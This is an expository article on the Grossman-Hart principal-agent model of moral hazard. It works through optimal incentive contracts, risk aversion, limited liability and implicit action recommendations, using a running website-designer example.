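# The Grossman-Hart principal-agent model with limited liability: payment vectors and implicit action recommendations

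## The principal, the agent and the hidden action

The principal-agent model is the standard economic model of delegation. A principal wants a task done and receives whatever it yields, while an agent does the work and bears its cost. The principal cannot see what the agent does, only the result, which depends partly on his work and partly on chance. She therefore offers him a contract that ties his pay to the result, and economists use the model to work out which contract is best for her. By convention, the principal is "she" and the agent is "he".

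The underlying problem is moral hazard, in which an agent may take actions that suit him but reduce what the two parties gain together. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström* (2016), the scientific background to that year's Nobel prize in economics, Adam Smith argued that sharecropping gave tenants too little reason to improve the land, and that company directors would not guard other people's money as anxiously as their own. Formal results date from the 1970s. In *An Analysis of the Principal-Agent Problem*, Grossman and Hart (1983) gave the problem a form that much subsequent work has kept, which is to find the best way for the principal to bring about any action the agent might take.

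The usual example is a salesperson. *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen, 2018) describes a company that cannot observe how hard he promotes its products but can count the orders. If harder work tends to bring more orders, it makes sense to pay him a commission. Car insurance has the same structure. The insurer is the principal, the car's owner is the agent, and the hidden action may be where he parks.

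All of this assumes that people respond to money, and there is decent evidence that they do. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cites Lazear's study of an auto glass company where output per worker rose by 44 percent after a move from fixed pay to piece rates. About half of the rise came from the incentive itself, and the rest from more productive workers choosing to work there.

### Actions, outcomes and rewards

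Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, set out the model in a simple finite form. The agent chooses one of n actions. Action i costs him c_i, which may stand for money he spends or for the money value of his trouble. The action leads to one of m outcomes, and q_ij is the probability that action i leads to outcome j. Outcome j brings the principal a reward r_j. The expected reward of action i is the average of the rewards, weighted by their probabilities:

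R_i = q_i1 r_1 + q_i2 r_2 + … + q_im r_m

Their running example has three actions and three outcomes. The last two columns follow from the others.

| Action | Cost c_i | Outcome 1 (reward 0) | Outcome 2 (reward 1) | Outcome 3 (reward 7) | Expected reward R_i | Welfare R_i − c_i |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 1/6 | 5/6 | 6 | 4 |

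The expected reward is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 7 = 4 for action 2 and 1/6 × 1 + 5/6 × 7 = 6 for action 3. Welfare is the expected reward minus the agent's cost. It is the two parties' combined gain, however they divide it, and it is highest under action 3.

*Algorithmic Contract Theory* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) begins with a website owner who hires a freelance designer, and that case can illustrate the numbers. Under action 1, the designer does nothing and the site earns nothing. Under action 2, he does a routine job, and the site is equally likely to earn 1 or 7. Under action 3, he does a careful job at twice the cost, and the chance of earning 7 rises to five in six.

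The owner can learn something about the designer's action from the result. If the site earns nothing, she knows the designer was idle. If it earns 1, she has reason to suspect a routine job, because that outcome is three times as likely under action 2 as under action 3. But a careful designer gets the same result one time in six, so she cannot be certain.

### The contract and the order of moves

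A contract is a list of payments (t_1, …, t_m), one for each outcome. The payments depend on outcomes because the principal cannot observe the action. Even where she can observe it, a court may have no way to verify it, and the consequence for the contract is the same. The expected payment for action i is

T_i = q_i1 t_1 + q_i2 t_2 + … + q_im t_m

Carroll (2021), in *Contract Theory*, gives the order of moves. The principal proposes a contract. The agent accepts it, or refuses and takes his outside option, which is whatever he would get without her. If he accepts, he chooses an action and bears its cost. Chance then determines the outcome, which both parties see, and the principal collects r_j and pays t_j. Making the offer take-it-or-leave-it is a stark assumption, but Carroll points out that bargaining would change less than one might think. A bargained contract that neither party could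 improve without hurting the other is also the principal's best contract for an agent with a suitably higher outside option.

In the basic version both parties are risk-neutral, so they value an uncertain sum of money at its average. The agent's expected utility from action i is then T_i − c_i, and the principal's is R_i − T_i. The payment cancels when these are added, leaving R_i − c_i, the welfare of the action. A contract therefore influences total welfare through the agent's choice of action, and determines how the two parties divide it.

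Two conditions say when the principal can count on an action. Incentive compatibility requires that the action give the agent at least as much expected utility as any other:

T_i − c_i ≥ T_k − c_k for every action k

Individual rationality requires that the agent expect at least as much from accepting the contract as from refusing it. If u is the value of his outside option, this means T_i − c_i ≥ u. In the running example, u is zero. When payments can take any value, this constraint is necessary because without it the principal could demand unlimited sums from an agent who could not refuse.

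### What each side knows

Only the agent's action is hidden from the principal. Both parties know the costs, the probabilities, the rewards and the outside option, so the principal can calculate which action the agent will choose under any contract. Under a well-designed contract, she knows that he takes the action she wants, but she cannot make his pay depend on it directly.

A type is a characteristic of the agent, such as his cost of effort, that he may know and the principal may not. The 2024 survey by Dütting and colleagues follows the economist Bernard Salanié in separating problems of hidden type from problems of hidden action, where the principal does not know what the agent does. The standard model has one type, so only the agent's action is hidden.

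*Contracts with Private Cost per Unit-of-Effort* (2021) treats a case that combines the two. The agent privately knows his cost c per unit of effort, and an action that takes γ_i units costs him γ_i times c. He first reports a value of c, which may be false. The report determines the list of payments, and he then chooses an action. If the three actions of the running example took 0, 1 and 2 units, an agent with c = 1 would have the costs in the table, while one with c = 1.5 would have costs of 0, 1.5 and 3. A principal who could not tell them apart would have to check whether either could gain by reporting the other's cost. With a single known type, she does not need this check, and one list of payments is enough.

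### One contract worked through

Suppose first that the owner offers a flat fee of 2. The designer's expected utility is 2 from action 1, 1 from action 2 and 0 from action 3. He therefore does nothing and she loses 2, which is an example of moral hazard.

The 2026 survey by Dütting and colleagues uses the example of the contract (0, 1, 3), which pays more for better results. The expected payments for the three actions are T_1 = 0, T_2 = 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 3 = 2, and T_3 = 1/6 × 1 + 5/6 × 3 = 8/3. After costs, the agent expects 0 from action 1, 1 from action 2 and 2/3 from action 3, so he takes action 2. The principal's expected profit is 4 − 2 = 2.

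The principal would have preferred action 3, which under the same payments would have brought her 6 − 8/3 = 10/3. The agent does not choose it because his expected pay would rise by only 2/3, while his cost would rise by 1. Moving from action 2 to action 3 raises the chance of the best outcome by one third, and that outcome pays him 2 more than the middle one. The move would raise the principal's expected reward by 2, but too little of that gain would go to the agent. The parties' combined expected payoff is therefore 3 under action 2, when it would have been 4 under action 3.

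### Selling the project

The natural benchmark for how much of this loss is due to the hidden action is the first best, which is what the principal could achieve if she could observe the action and write it into the contract. In the example, she would pay 2 for action 3 and nothing otherwise. The agent would just cover his cost, and she would keep 6 − 2 = 4. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, calls this a forcing contract because it penalises any other action.

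Yet she can get the same 4 without seeing the action if payments may be negative, meaning that the agent pays her. Suppose she offers (−4, −3, 3), which is the reward minus 4 in each outcome. In effect, she sells him the project for 4 and lets him keep whatever it earns. His expected payments are −4 for action 1, 0 for action 2 and 2 for action 3, and after costs he expects −4, −1 and 0. Action 3 is his best choice, and it leaves him as well off as refusing. The principal receives 4 in every outcome. If indifference isn't enough to make him sign, a price slightly below 4 would make him strictly prefer to accept and would reduce her payoff only slightly.

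Carroll proves that this works in general. Let W* be the highest welfare that any action achieves, and let the principal pay

t_j = r_j − W* + u

for each outcome j. If the agent takes action i, his expected utility is R_i − c_i − W* + u, which is the welfare of the action plus a constant. The constant is the same whatever he does, so he does best by choosing the action with the highest welfare. The contract is thus incentive compatible for that action. His utility then equals u, so it is individually rational too, and the principal receives W* − u.

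No other contract can bring the principal more. Under any contract, her utility and the agent's add up to the welfare of the chosen action, which is at most W*. The agent refuses any contract that gives him less than u, so the principal can get at most W* − u, which the sale already gives her. The argument depends on the probabilities only through the expected rewards, so it holds however noisy the outcomes are as evidence of effort.

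An older proof, in Harris and Raviv's *Optimal Incentive Contracts with Imperfect Information* (1979), shows that a principal who faces a risk-neutral agent has nothing to gain from monitoring him. The proof starts from an arbitrary contract, which may even depend on the observed action, and calls the principal's expected share k. It then replaces this contract with one that gives the agent the whole reward minus k. The principal now gets k for certain. The agent is risk-neutral, so he is exactly as well off as before if he takes the same action, and he gains if another action suits him better. The result holds even if the principal dislikes risk, and it does not depend on who has the bargaining power. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences compares the arrangement to a franchise, in which the agent pays a fixed fee and keeps the revenue. The fee can divide the gains in any proportion. At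 a fee of 3 in the example, the designer still takes action 3 and expects to keep 1.

The result also holds in much richer settings. Li (2026), in *Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings*, studies a project that runs over many periods while the agent privately learns how promising it is. The principal still obtains the full first-best surplus if she can contract on effort, or if payments may be negative and the agent need only break even in expectation.

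### Why the sale may be impossible

Hidden action therefore does harm only when there is also an obstacle to the sale. Carroll names two main ones, risk aversion and limited liability.

The sale moves all the risk to the agent. In the example, the principal gets 4 whatever happens. The designer who has done a careful job ends up with 3 − 2 = 1 five times in six and −3 − 2 = −5 the sixth time, which averages to zero. A risk-neutral agent would accept this, but a risk-averse agent, who would give up some expected pay for a steadier income, would refuse. The principal does better to insure him partly, but insurance weakens his reason to work. Holmstrom assumes risk aversion because with a risk-neutral agent there would be no problem left to study, and Grossman and Hart's analysis also centres on the risk-averse agent.

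The other obstacle, which applies even to an agent who does not mind risk, is that he may not have the money. Two of the three payments in (−4, −3, 3) run from the designer to the owner, and even if the designer works carefully he needs 3 in reserve for the bad case. Large payments from agent to principal may also be illegal. Dütting and colleagues note in their 2018 paper that a salesperson does not typically buy the company from its owner. Limited liability adds these constraints to the model by setting a minimum payment, usually zero. With that minimum, the best contract in the running example is (0, 0, 3), which still leads the agent to take action 3 but leaves the principal 3.5 instead of 4.

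## Grossman and Hart's model with a risk-averse agent

A principal who cannot sell the project to a risk-averse agent must still leave him some risk to give him a reason to work, and must pay him for bearing it. Finding the cheapest way to do this is harder than it looks, and Grossman and Hart's paper mainly provides a method for doing so.

From here on, u(w) is the utility the agent gets from a payment w, and ū is the utility of his outside option. The function u is concave, which means each additional unit of money adds less utility than the one before. Such an agent prefers a certain payment of 2 to an even chance of 0 or 4. His expected utility from an action is the probability-weighted average of u(w) over the outcomes, minus the cost of the action.

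### The first-order approach and its flaw

Economists in the 1970s usually treated effort as a continuous quantity a. Incentive compatibility then consists of infinitely many conditions, one for every other level of effort that the agent might choose. Hart and Holmstrom (1986), in *The Theory of Contracts*, describe the standard way round this, which was to replace them all with a single condition: at the effort the principal wants, the slope of the agent's expected utility must be zero. This is the first-order approach. Let f(x, a) be the probability density of outcome x under effort a, and f_a its rate of change as effort rises. The best pay for a risk-neutral principal to offer then satisfies

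1/u′(w(x)) = λ + μ f_a(x, a)/f(x, a)

The left side is the amount of money it takes to give the agent one more unit of utility after outcome x. On the right, λ is the shadow price of the individual rationality constraint, and μ is the shadow price of the incentive constraint. If μ were zero, the agent would be fully insured, with the same pay after every outcome. Holmstrom proved that μ is positive, so pay is above the insured level after outcomes that extra effort makes more likely, and below it after outcomes that extra effort makes less likely.

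His example is a machine repairman. The machine runs for a time x before it next breaks down, and the principal earns x. The repairman's effort a is the average of x. He gets utility 2√w from a payment w, and effort lowers his utility by a². With a particular weight on the repairman's utility, the formula gives pay of (1/4 + x/2)². His utility from pay is then 1/2 + x, which averages 1/2 + a, so his expected utility after subtracting effort is 1/2 + a − a². This has a single peak at a = 1/2, so he chooses the effort for which the principal designed the pay. If she could see his effort, she would ask for a = 1 at the same weight.

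But a zero slope does not always mark a maximum. Suppose that effort a lies between 0 and 1 and costs the agent a units of utility, that the chance of success is a², and that success gives him b more units of utility than failure. His expected net gain from effort is ba² − a. To obtain a = 1/2, the first-order approach sets b = 1, which makes the slope zero there. But a² − a is −1/4 at a = 1/2 and zero at both a = 0 and a = 1, so half effort is his worst choice. The example depends on increasing returns, meaning that the second half of the effort raises the chance of success more than the first. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2019), in *The Informativeness Principle Without the First-Order Approach*, think this is common over some range of effort, and mention searching for a blockbuster drug and writing a best-selling book.

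James Mirrlees pointed out the problem in the mid-1970s. Solving the simplified problem and then checking whether the agent would choose the intended effort only partly gets round it. The solution is correct if he would, but Stole (1993), in *Lectures on the Theory of Contracts*, explains why the formula may not help find the right one if he wouldn't. Under the best contract, the agent may be indifferent between the intended effort and a very different level, such as none. The principal has to set the pay to keep him from switching to that other level, and the formula has no term for this. The true optimum may therefore not be among the formula's solutions, and a principal who relies on it can recommend the wrong action. Holmstrom acknowledged the difficulty in his 1979 paper and said he had to leave the question of validity open.

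### What Grossman and Hart assume

Grossman and Hart keep every incentive constraint and make the problem manageable in another way. They take the number of outcomes to be finite and, in the basic version, the principal to be risk-neutral. The agent's utility from action a and payment w has the form

G(a) + K(a) u(w), with K(a) > 0

where u is continuous, strictly increasing and concave. Chaigneau and colleagues note that utility has this form exactly when the agent's ranking of money gambles does not depend on his action. The assumption excludes someone who becomes more cautious about money after a hard day's work. A further condition is that his ranking of the actions, at a fixed payment, must not depend on how large the payment is. If K is constant, utility is additively separable, and setting K = 1 and G = −c gives the familiar u(w) − c. If G is zero, it is multiplicatively separable.

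The model also assumes that the function u is defined for all payments above some lower limit, which may be minus infinity, and that u falls without bound as the payment approaches that limit. The logarithm of w satisfies this assumption with a limit of zero, but the repairman's 2√w does not, because it is never negative. Under this assumption, the principal can always make the agent worse off after any outcome, an ability the principal loses under limited liability.

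The last assumption is that every outcome has a positive probability under every action. Otherwise, some outcome might occur only if the agent disobeyed, and the principal could threaten a ruinous payment for that outcome without ever expecting to impose it. Chaigneau and colleagues make the same assumption to ensure that a best contract exists. Outcomes that are very unlikely but possible under the intended action raise a related issue, covered with the limits on payments.

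### The cheapest scheme for each action

For each action i, the principal first finds the lowest expected payment C_i that will lead the agent to choose it. She then picks the action with the highest R_i − C_i. The rewards do not affect C_i, which depends only on the probabilities and the agent's preferences.

Written in money, the first step is awkward. With additively separable utility, the constraint that action i be at least as good for the agent as action k is

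(q_i1 − q_k1) u(t_1) + … + (q_im − q_km) u(t_m) ≥ c_i − c_k

Some of the weights are positive and some negative, so the curved function u enters with both signs. The average of two acceptable lists of payments may therefore not be acceptable, and a search that improves the contract in small steps may stop at one that is best only among nearby contracts.

Grossman and Hart's device is to let the principal choose utilities instead of payments. Let v_j = u(t_j) be the utility of the payment for outcome j, and let h(v) be the payment that yields utility v. The problem for action i becomes

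minimise q_i1 h(v_1) + … + q_im h(v_m)

subject to

- incentive compatibility: Σ_j q_ij v_j − c_i ≥ Σ_j q_kj v_j − c_k for every other action k
- individual rationality: Σ_j q_ij v_j − c_i ≥ ū

Every constraint is now linear in the v_j, so the average of two acceptable lists is always acceptable. The curvature has moved into the objective, where it does no harm. Because u is concave, its inverse h is convex, meaning that each further unit of utility costs more money than the last. The average of two lists of utilities therefore costs no more than the average of their costs. A problem of this kind is called a convex program, and any solution that no small change can improve is the best overall. (For a risk-neutral agent h is a straight line, and the problem is a linear program.)

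The same change of variable shows why the individual rationality constraint binds, meaning that the agent's expected utility is exactly ū. If it were higher, the principal could lower all the v_j by the same small amount. The agent's expected utility from every action would fall equally, so his ranking of the actions would not change, and he would still accept the contract. But the principal would pay less after every outcome, so the original scheme could not have been the cheapest. This argument requires that each v_j can be lowered, which the assumption about very low payments ensures.

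The argument also needs additive separability, since otherwise K(a) would make the cut lower the agent's utility more under some actions than others. Grossman and Hart prove that the participation constraint also binds in the multiplicative case. With the general form of utility, the cheapest scheme may give the agent more utility than his outside option.

### The running example with a risk-averse designer

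Suppose now that the website designer from the running example is risk-averse, with

u(w) = 10(1 − e^(−w/10))

and an outside utility of zero. A payment of 1 gives him utility 0.95 and a payment of 5 gives him 3.93, while losing 5 costs him 6.49. The function has no lower bound, as the method requires. The probabilities do not quite fit Grossman and Hart's assumptions, because a site that earns nothing proves that the designer was idle. This makes idleness free to deter. The owner need only pay nothing for that outcome, and in this example a best contract exists anyway.

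To obtain the careful job, action 3, she must make it at least as attractive as the routine job, action 2. The constraint is

1/6 v_2 + 5/6 v_3 − 2 ≥ 1/2 v_2 + 1/2 v_3 − 1

which simplifies to v_3 − v_2 ≥ 3, so the best outcome has to be worth three more units of utility to him than the middle one. Individual rationality requires 1/6 v_2 + 5/6 v_3 ≥ 2. A wider gap than necessary would only add risk, so at the cheapest scheme both constraints hold with equality. Substituting v_3 = v_2 + 3 gives v_2 + 2.5 = 2, and hence v_2 = −0.5 and v_3 = 2.5.

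The payment that yields utility v is −10 ln(1 − v/10). The owner therefore pays −10 ln 1.05, or about −0.49, when the site earns 1, and −10 ln 0.75, or about 2.88, when it earns 7. The payment is negative in the middle outcome, so the designer pays the owner. The owner's expected cost is 1/6 × (−0.49) + 5/6 × 2.88, or about 2.32.

If she could see his effort, she would pay him a fixed −10 ln 0.8, or about 2.23, for a careful job. The difference of roughly 0.08 is the risk premium, the extra expected pay he needs because his income is uncertain. She keeps about 3.68 instead of 3.77. The other actions are cheaper to bring about:

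| Action | Payments for outcomes 1, 2 and 3 | Expected cost C_i | Cost if she could see the action | R_i − C_i |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0, 1.05, 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 2.95 |
| 3 | 0, −0.49, 2.88 | 2.32 | 2.23 | 3.68 |

The routine job needs no risk premium, because the owner pays the same for either of its possible results and the designer has no reason to take more care than the owner asks for. The owner still prefers the careful job, by 3.68 to 2.95. Under the scheme for action 3, the designer is indifferent between all three actions, so the calculation assumes favourable tie-breaking, meaning that she takes the one the owner prefers. A slightly wider gap between the two payments would remove the need for this assumption at almost no cost.

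When the designer is more risk-averse, hidden effort can change which job the owner chooses as well as what it costs her. Replacing both tens in the utility function with fours leaves the utilities v_2 and v_3 needed for the careful job unchanged, but 2.5 units of utility now cost 3.92 in money, and the expected cost rises to 3.19. The owner would keep 2.81 from the careful job and 2.85 from the routine job, so she chooses the routine job. If she could see his effort, she would pay 2.77 for the careful job and keep 3.23.

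### What the method shows about the shape of pay

One might expect pay to rise with results. Dean (2017), in *G5212*, a set of lecture slides on game theory, derives the finite counterpart of the first-order formula. If the principal wants action i, the cheapest payments satisfy

1/u′(t_j) = λ + Σ_k μ_k (1 − q_kj/q_ij)

The sum runs over all the other actions, and μ_k is positive only if the agent is indifferent between actions i and k. The likelihood ratio q_kj/q_ij is above one when outcome j is more likely under action k than under action i, and the payment for outcome j then goes down.

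In the running example, λ is about 1.27 and only the routine job has a positive μ_k, about 0.16. The likelihood ratio for the middle outcome is 3, so the right side is 1.27 − 2 × 0.16, or about 0.95, which corresponds to the payment of −0.49. For the best outcome, the ratio is 0.6 and the right side is about 1.33, which corresponds to the payment of 2.88.

Hart and Holmstrom point out that the best payments look as though the principal were inferring the agent's action from the outcome, although she already knows the action. The outcome's value to her affects the payments only through what it indicates about his action.

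This is why little holds in general. According to Dean, Grossman and Hart can establish without further assumptions only that the agent's pay cannot fall throughout as outcomes improve, and neither can the amount the principal keeps. There is at least one pair of outcomes for which the better one gives the agent more and leaves the principal with no less. With only two outcomes and two actions, the agent gets a base payment plus a share of the difference in reward.

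With three outcomes, pay may already go down and then up. Stole gives a case with two levels of effort:

| Effort | Low outcome | Middle outcome | High outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Low | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

High effort improves the prospects because it raises both the probability of the high outcome and the probability of at least the middle outcome. But the middle outcome is the strongest sign of low effort, because it is four times as likely under low effort as under high effort. The low outcome is nearly equally likely under both effort levels. A principal who wants high effort therefore pays least for the middle outcome.

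Hart and Holmstrom show that the model permits almost any shape of pay schedule. They start with any example in which the best pay rises with output, and relabel each level of output with a number that rises in proportion to the pay it earns. Pay is then a linear function of output, and the same payments are still the cheapest because relabelling doesn't change the evidence about effort. Other relabellings produce other curves, so the model cannot explain why commissions and sharecropping contracts are so often linear.

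### When pay must rise

The usual remedy is to assume the monotone likelihood ratio property, which says that better outcomes are relatively more likely under costlier actions. Formally, for a costlier action i and a cheaper action k, and for a better outcome j and a worse outcome l,

q_ij/q_il ≥ q_kj/q_kl

This rules out Stole's example. It ensures that pay rises with the outcome when the agent has only two actions and the principal wants the costlier one. With more actions, pay may not always rise, because the agent may be tempted to work either harder or less hard than the principal wants. In the formula, the term for a cheaper action k pushes pay up as outcomes improve, while the term for a costlier one pushes it down.

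A small example shows the conflict:

| Action | Cost | Worst outcome | Middle outcome | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Suppose that the agent has the designer's original utility function and the principal wants action 2. Although the monotone likelihood ratio property holds, she has to pay less for the best outcome than for the middle one. If she deterred action 1 while paying at least as much for the best outcome, moving from action 2 to action 3 would raise the agent's expected utility from pay by at least two-thirds of a unit. His disutility would rise by only half a unit, so he would prefer action 3. The utilities that minimize her expected payment are −1.5, 2.5 and 1.5 for the worst, middle and best outcomes, and the corresponding payments are about −1.40, 2.88 and 1.63.

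The example assumes that the principal wants action 2. Chaigneau and colleagues note that for any action that can be implemented, some benefit to the principal would make her want it. Grossman and Hart found their own counterexample. Ke and Ryan (2017) call it troubling in *Monotonicity of optimal contracts without the first-order approach*, because contracts that pay less for better results are rare in practice.

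Pay rises with the outcome if only the temptations to do less work matter. One such case is when the principal wants the costliest action, as in the running example. Another is when the probabilities also satisfy the convexity of the distribution function condition. This condition compares an action with a gamble between a cheaper action and a costlier one that has the same average cost. The action must be no more likely than the gamble to produce an outcome at or below any given level. Roughly, this means that effort has decreasing returns.

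Dean proves that the two conditions together are enough. He first removes every action costlier than the desired one, i. The best scheme for this reduced problem pays more for better outcomes and leaves the agent indifferent between i and some less costly action l. Dean then puts the costlier actions back and supposes that the agent strictly prefers one of them, k, to i. A gamble between l and k with the same average cost as i would then be strictly better for the agent than i. But by the convexity condition, the outcomes of i are at least as good as those of the gamble, and since pay rises with outcomes, i must be at least as good for the agent as the gamble. This contradiction shows that the scheme still works in the full problem.

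The three-action example fails the convexity condition. Taking action 1 with probability one-third and action 3 with probability two-thirds costs 1 on average, the same as action 2, but leads to the worst outcome 27 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for action 2.

The condition is very restrictive. Chaigneau and colleagues note that when output is effort plus random noise, the condition requires larger values of the noise always to be more likely than smaller ones. The bell-shaped normal distribution does not satisfy this, and neither do most other standard distributions. Hart and Holmstrom knew of no family of distributions of this effort-plus-noise form that met both conditions.

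Ke and Ryan have since found a way to do without it when outcomes form a continuous range instead of a short list. They prove that, under some technical assumptions, the monotone likelihood ratio property is then enough to guarantee a best contract with non-decreasing pay, even where the first-order approach fails. In their analysis, the contract is determined by a single constraint that keeps the agent from switching to one other action. They attribute the difference to the principal having too little flexibility to make pay follow the likelihood ratios when the list of outcomes is short.

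There may also be a practical reason for pay to rise with output. Stole observes that an agent who can secretly destroy output will do so whenever a lower result pays better. The principal then has to add rising pay as a constraint, whatever the likelihood ratios are.

### Which information should affect pay

The model has much more definite implications for what pay should depend on. Suppose the principal can observe a signal s, such as a supervisor's report or a competitor's results, as well as the outcome x. Holmstrom asked when she should use it. In the first-order formula, pay depends on s only if the ratio f_a/f does. The signal therefore has value if and only if it carries information about effort that the outcome does not. Economists call this the informativeness principle.

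The signal's noise affects how much weight the principal should give it, but not whether she should use it. If the signal adds no information about effort, she should ignore it, because using it would expose the agent to more risk without improving his incentives.

Holmstrom applied the idea to insurance. If a driver's care affects the chance of an accident but not its severity, the size of the loss provides no evidence about care. The driver should then pay the same amount for every accident, as under a policy with a fixed deductible. Hart and Holmstrom use the principle to explain why firms compare workers who face the same conditions. If sales are poor everywhere, one salesperson's poor sales reveal less about his effort. Paying him partly according to how he compares with the others reduces his risk, so it can be worthwhile even if competition motivates no one.

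Holmstrom's proof of the informativeness principle uses the first-order approach, so it considers only small departures from the intended effort. Chaigneau and colleagues examine the principle in Grossman and Hart's setting, with finitely many actions and all the incentive constraints. They describe an employee who can work on a sound project, shirk, or spend the firm's money on a hopeless project that interests him. The hours he spends in the office are informative about shirking. But if the hopeless project tempts him more than shirking does, he will be in the office anyway, so a record of his hours has no value to the employer.

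They therefore define a signal as globally informative if it helps to distinguish the intended action from every other action. Even a globally informative signal can have no value. When the agent is indifferent between the intended action and several others, a change in pay that weakens one temptation may strengthen another by exactly the same amount. Chaigneau and colleagues prove that such cases occur only in a set of parameters of measure zero, and that outside it every globally informative signal reduces the principal's cost. Holmstrom's principle therefore still holds almost always, provided that "informative" covers large departures from the intended action as well as small ones.

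### How often the first-order approach works

Much applied work still relies on the first-order approach because its formula is convenient. Azevedo and Wolff (2025), in *Broad Validity of the First-Order Approach in Moral Hazard*, argue that this is usually safe. In a model with a risk-averse agent and a minimum payment of zero, they prove that for any given positive effort, the approach is valid once the agent's outside option is good enough. Their main substantive condition is a form of the monotone likelihood ratio property. They also place some restrictions on the utility function and on how the probabilities behave for very low output.

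In their leading example, output is normally distributed around the agent's effort with a standard deviation of $50,000, and the agent has logarithmic utility and initial wealth of $50,000. The approach is valid for all the positive outside wages they illustrate, up to $50,000, but fails when the agent's outside option is equivalent to a wage of −$1,000.

An agent with a poor outside option will accept harsh terms, so the principal pays him nothing unless output comes close to what she intends. He may then do as well by giving up, a distant alternative that the first-order formula does not account for. If he has a better outside option, she must offer him more. Pay then starts at lower levels of output, and moderate effort becomes more attractive than giving up. Azevedo and Wolff explain that earlier work was more pessimistic because its conditions had to guarantee the formula's validity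 for every outside option, including very poor ones, for which it fails even in this simple example.

The theorem does not specify in general how good the outside option must be, and it applies only to effort that varies along a single scale. Chaigneau and colleagues list decisions that have no such scale, including where to build a factory, whom to promote and which corporate strategy to follow. For these decisions, the slope of the agent's utility is undefined, so the principal has to compare the actions one by one, as Grossman and Hart do.

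## The contract as a payment vector with an implied action

Grossman and Hart's method gives the principal a list of payments and an action that those payments should bring about. She can commit to the payments because both parties see the outcome, but she cannot enforce the action, so some economists include it in the contract and others leave it out. Including it matters only when the agent is indifferent between actions, as he usually is under the best contract.

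From here on, the agent is risk-neutral again and no payment may be negative. The principal knows the agent's costs and probabilities. A standard contract consists of a payment vector t = (t_1, …, t_m) and an action i that is incentive compatible and individually rational under those payments. In the running example, individual rationality holds automatically. The designer can do nothing at no cost and payments are never negative, so his best action gives him at least his outside option of zero.

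### Three ways of writing it

The shortest way to specify a contract is to write down only the payments, as Carroll does in *Robustness and Linear Contracts* (2015) and Dütting and colleagues do in their 2018 paper. The agent then takes whichever action gives him the highest expected utility. If several actions tie, he takes the one that is best for the principal. The 2026 survey by Dütting and colleagues calls this the canonical tie-breaking rule.

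In the 2021 chapter, Carroll defines a contract as a pair of an action and a payment vector, to leave no doubt about what an agent with several best actions will do. Under this definition, the payments (0, 0, 3) belong to two valid contracts, one recommending action 2 and the other action 3, because the designer expects 0.5 from either action.

The principal reaches the same optimum whether she writes the contract as a payment vector with a recommended action or as a payment vector alone. In an optimal pair of payments and action, no other action that the agent likes equally well under those payments gives the principal more, because she would have recommended that one instead. An agent who breaks ties in her favour therefore chooses the action in the pair, so she can leave it out of the contract. Conversely, a payment vector and a tie-breaking rule determine an action, which she can always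 add to the contract.

The two definitions differ only for contracts that are not optimal. Suppose the designer had a fourth option that cost 1.5 and earned 1 with probability 1/3 and 7 with probability 2/3. Its cost and probabilities are halfway between those of actions 2 and 3, so under any payments his utility from it is the average of his utilities from those two, and he can never strictly prefer it to both. A pair can recommend this option with the payments (0, 0, 3), which make him indifferent between it and actions 2 and 3 and leave the owner an expected profit of 3. Under favourable tie-breaking, no payments would lead to the fourth option, because he would choose action 3 whenever he was indifferent.

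The third way comes from Myerson (1982), in *Optimal coordination mechanisms in generalized principal-agent problems*, which covers a much wider class of problems where a principal coordinates several agents who may have private information as well as hidden actions. As Forges, Koessler and Salamanca (2024) summarise the framework in *Interacting mechanisms*, each agent confidentially reports what he knows. The principal then chooses the things she controls, which Forges et al. call enforceable actions, and privately recommends an action to each agent. The mechanism is incentive compatible if each agent does best by reporting honestly and following his recommendation when the others do the same.

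The obedience condition requires that an agent do at least as well by following the principal's recommendations as by any plan for disobeying them, such as doing a routine job whenever she recommends a careful one. With one agent of known type, there is nothing to report. The principal's enforceable action is the payment vector, she recommends a single action i, and a plan for disobeying is some other action k. The obedience condition is then T_i − c_i ≥ T_k − c_k for every k, which is the incentive compatibility condition. Myerson's Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (2007), describes moral hazard as the problem of getting people to act obediently.

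Myerson's framework adds a proof of the revelation principle, which is that the principal would gain nothing from more elaborate communication. Suppose the owner offers (0, 1, 3) and asks for a careful job. The designer does a routine job, as the earlier calculation showed. The owner could have offered the same payments and recommended the routine job, with the same result. The designer would follow that recommendation because the routine job is already his best choice under those payments. The owner can therefore ignore recommendations the designer would not follow when looking for the best contract.

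The principal could also choose the payment vector at random and tell the agent only which action to take. A risk-neutral agent values unknown payments at their average. Each recommendation, combined with the average payments that accompany it, is therefore a standard contract, and the lottery cannot earn the principal more than the best of these contracts. *Contracts with Private Cost per Unit-of-Effort* includes a proof that random recommendations do not help the principal in its richer model either.

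### What "implicit" means

In *Contracts with Private Cost per Unit-of-Effort*, Tal Alon, Paul Dütting and Inbal Talgam-Cohen use one rule to assign a recommended action to each cost per unit of effort that the agent might report, and another to assign the payments. If only one cost is possible, each rule has a single value, so the contract reduces to "a single payment vector and an (implicit) action recommendation".

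The brackets are there because the recommendation is part of the contract but does not need to be written down. The agent can work it out from the payments, his costs and the probabilities, and favourable tie-breaking settles any case in which these leave him indifferent. Elsewhere in the paper, a standard contract is "simply a vector of m payments", which is the same thing with the recommendation left out. (An agent with a private type may need to be told the recommendation, while a principal who does not know all his actions may be unable to give one.)

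A recommendation is weaker than an order, which would carry a penalty for disobedience. If the owner recommends a careful job and the designer does a routine one, the designer still gets 3 when the site earns 7 and nothing when it earns 1. Alon, Dütting and Talgam-Cohen contrast the recommended action with an auction's allocation, which the auction can enforce.

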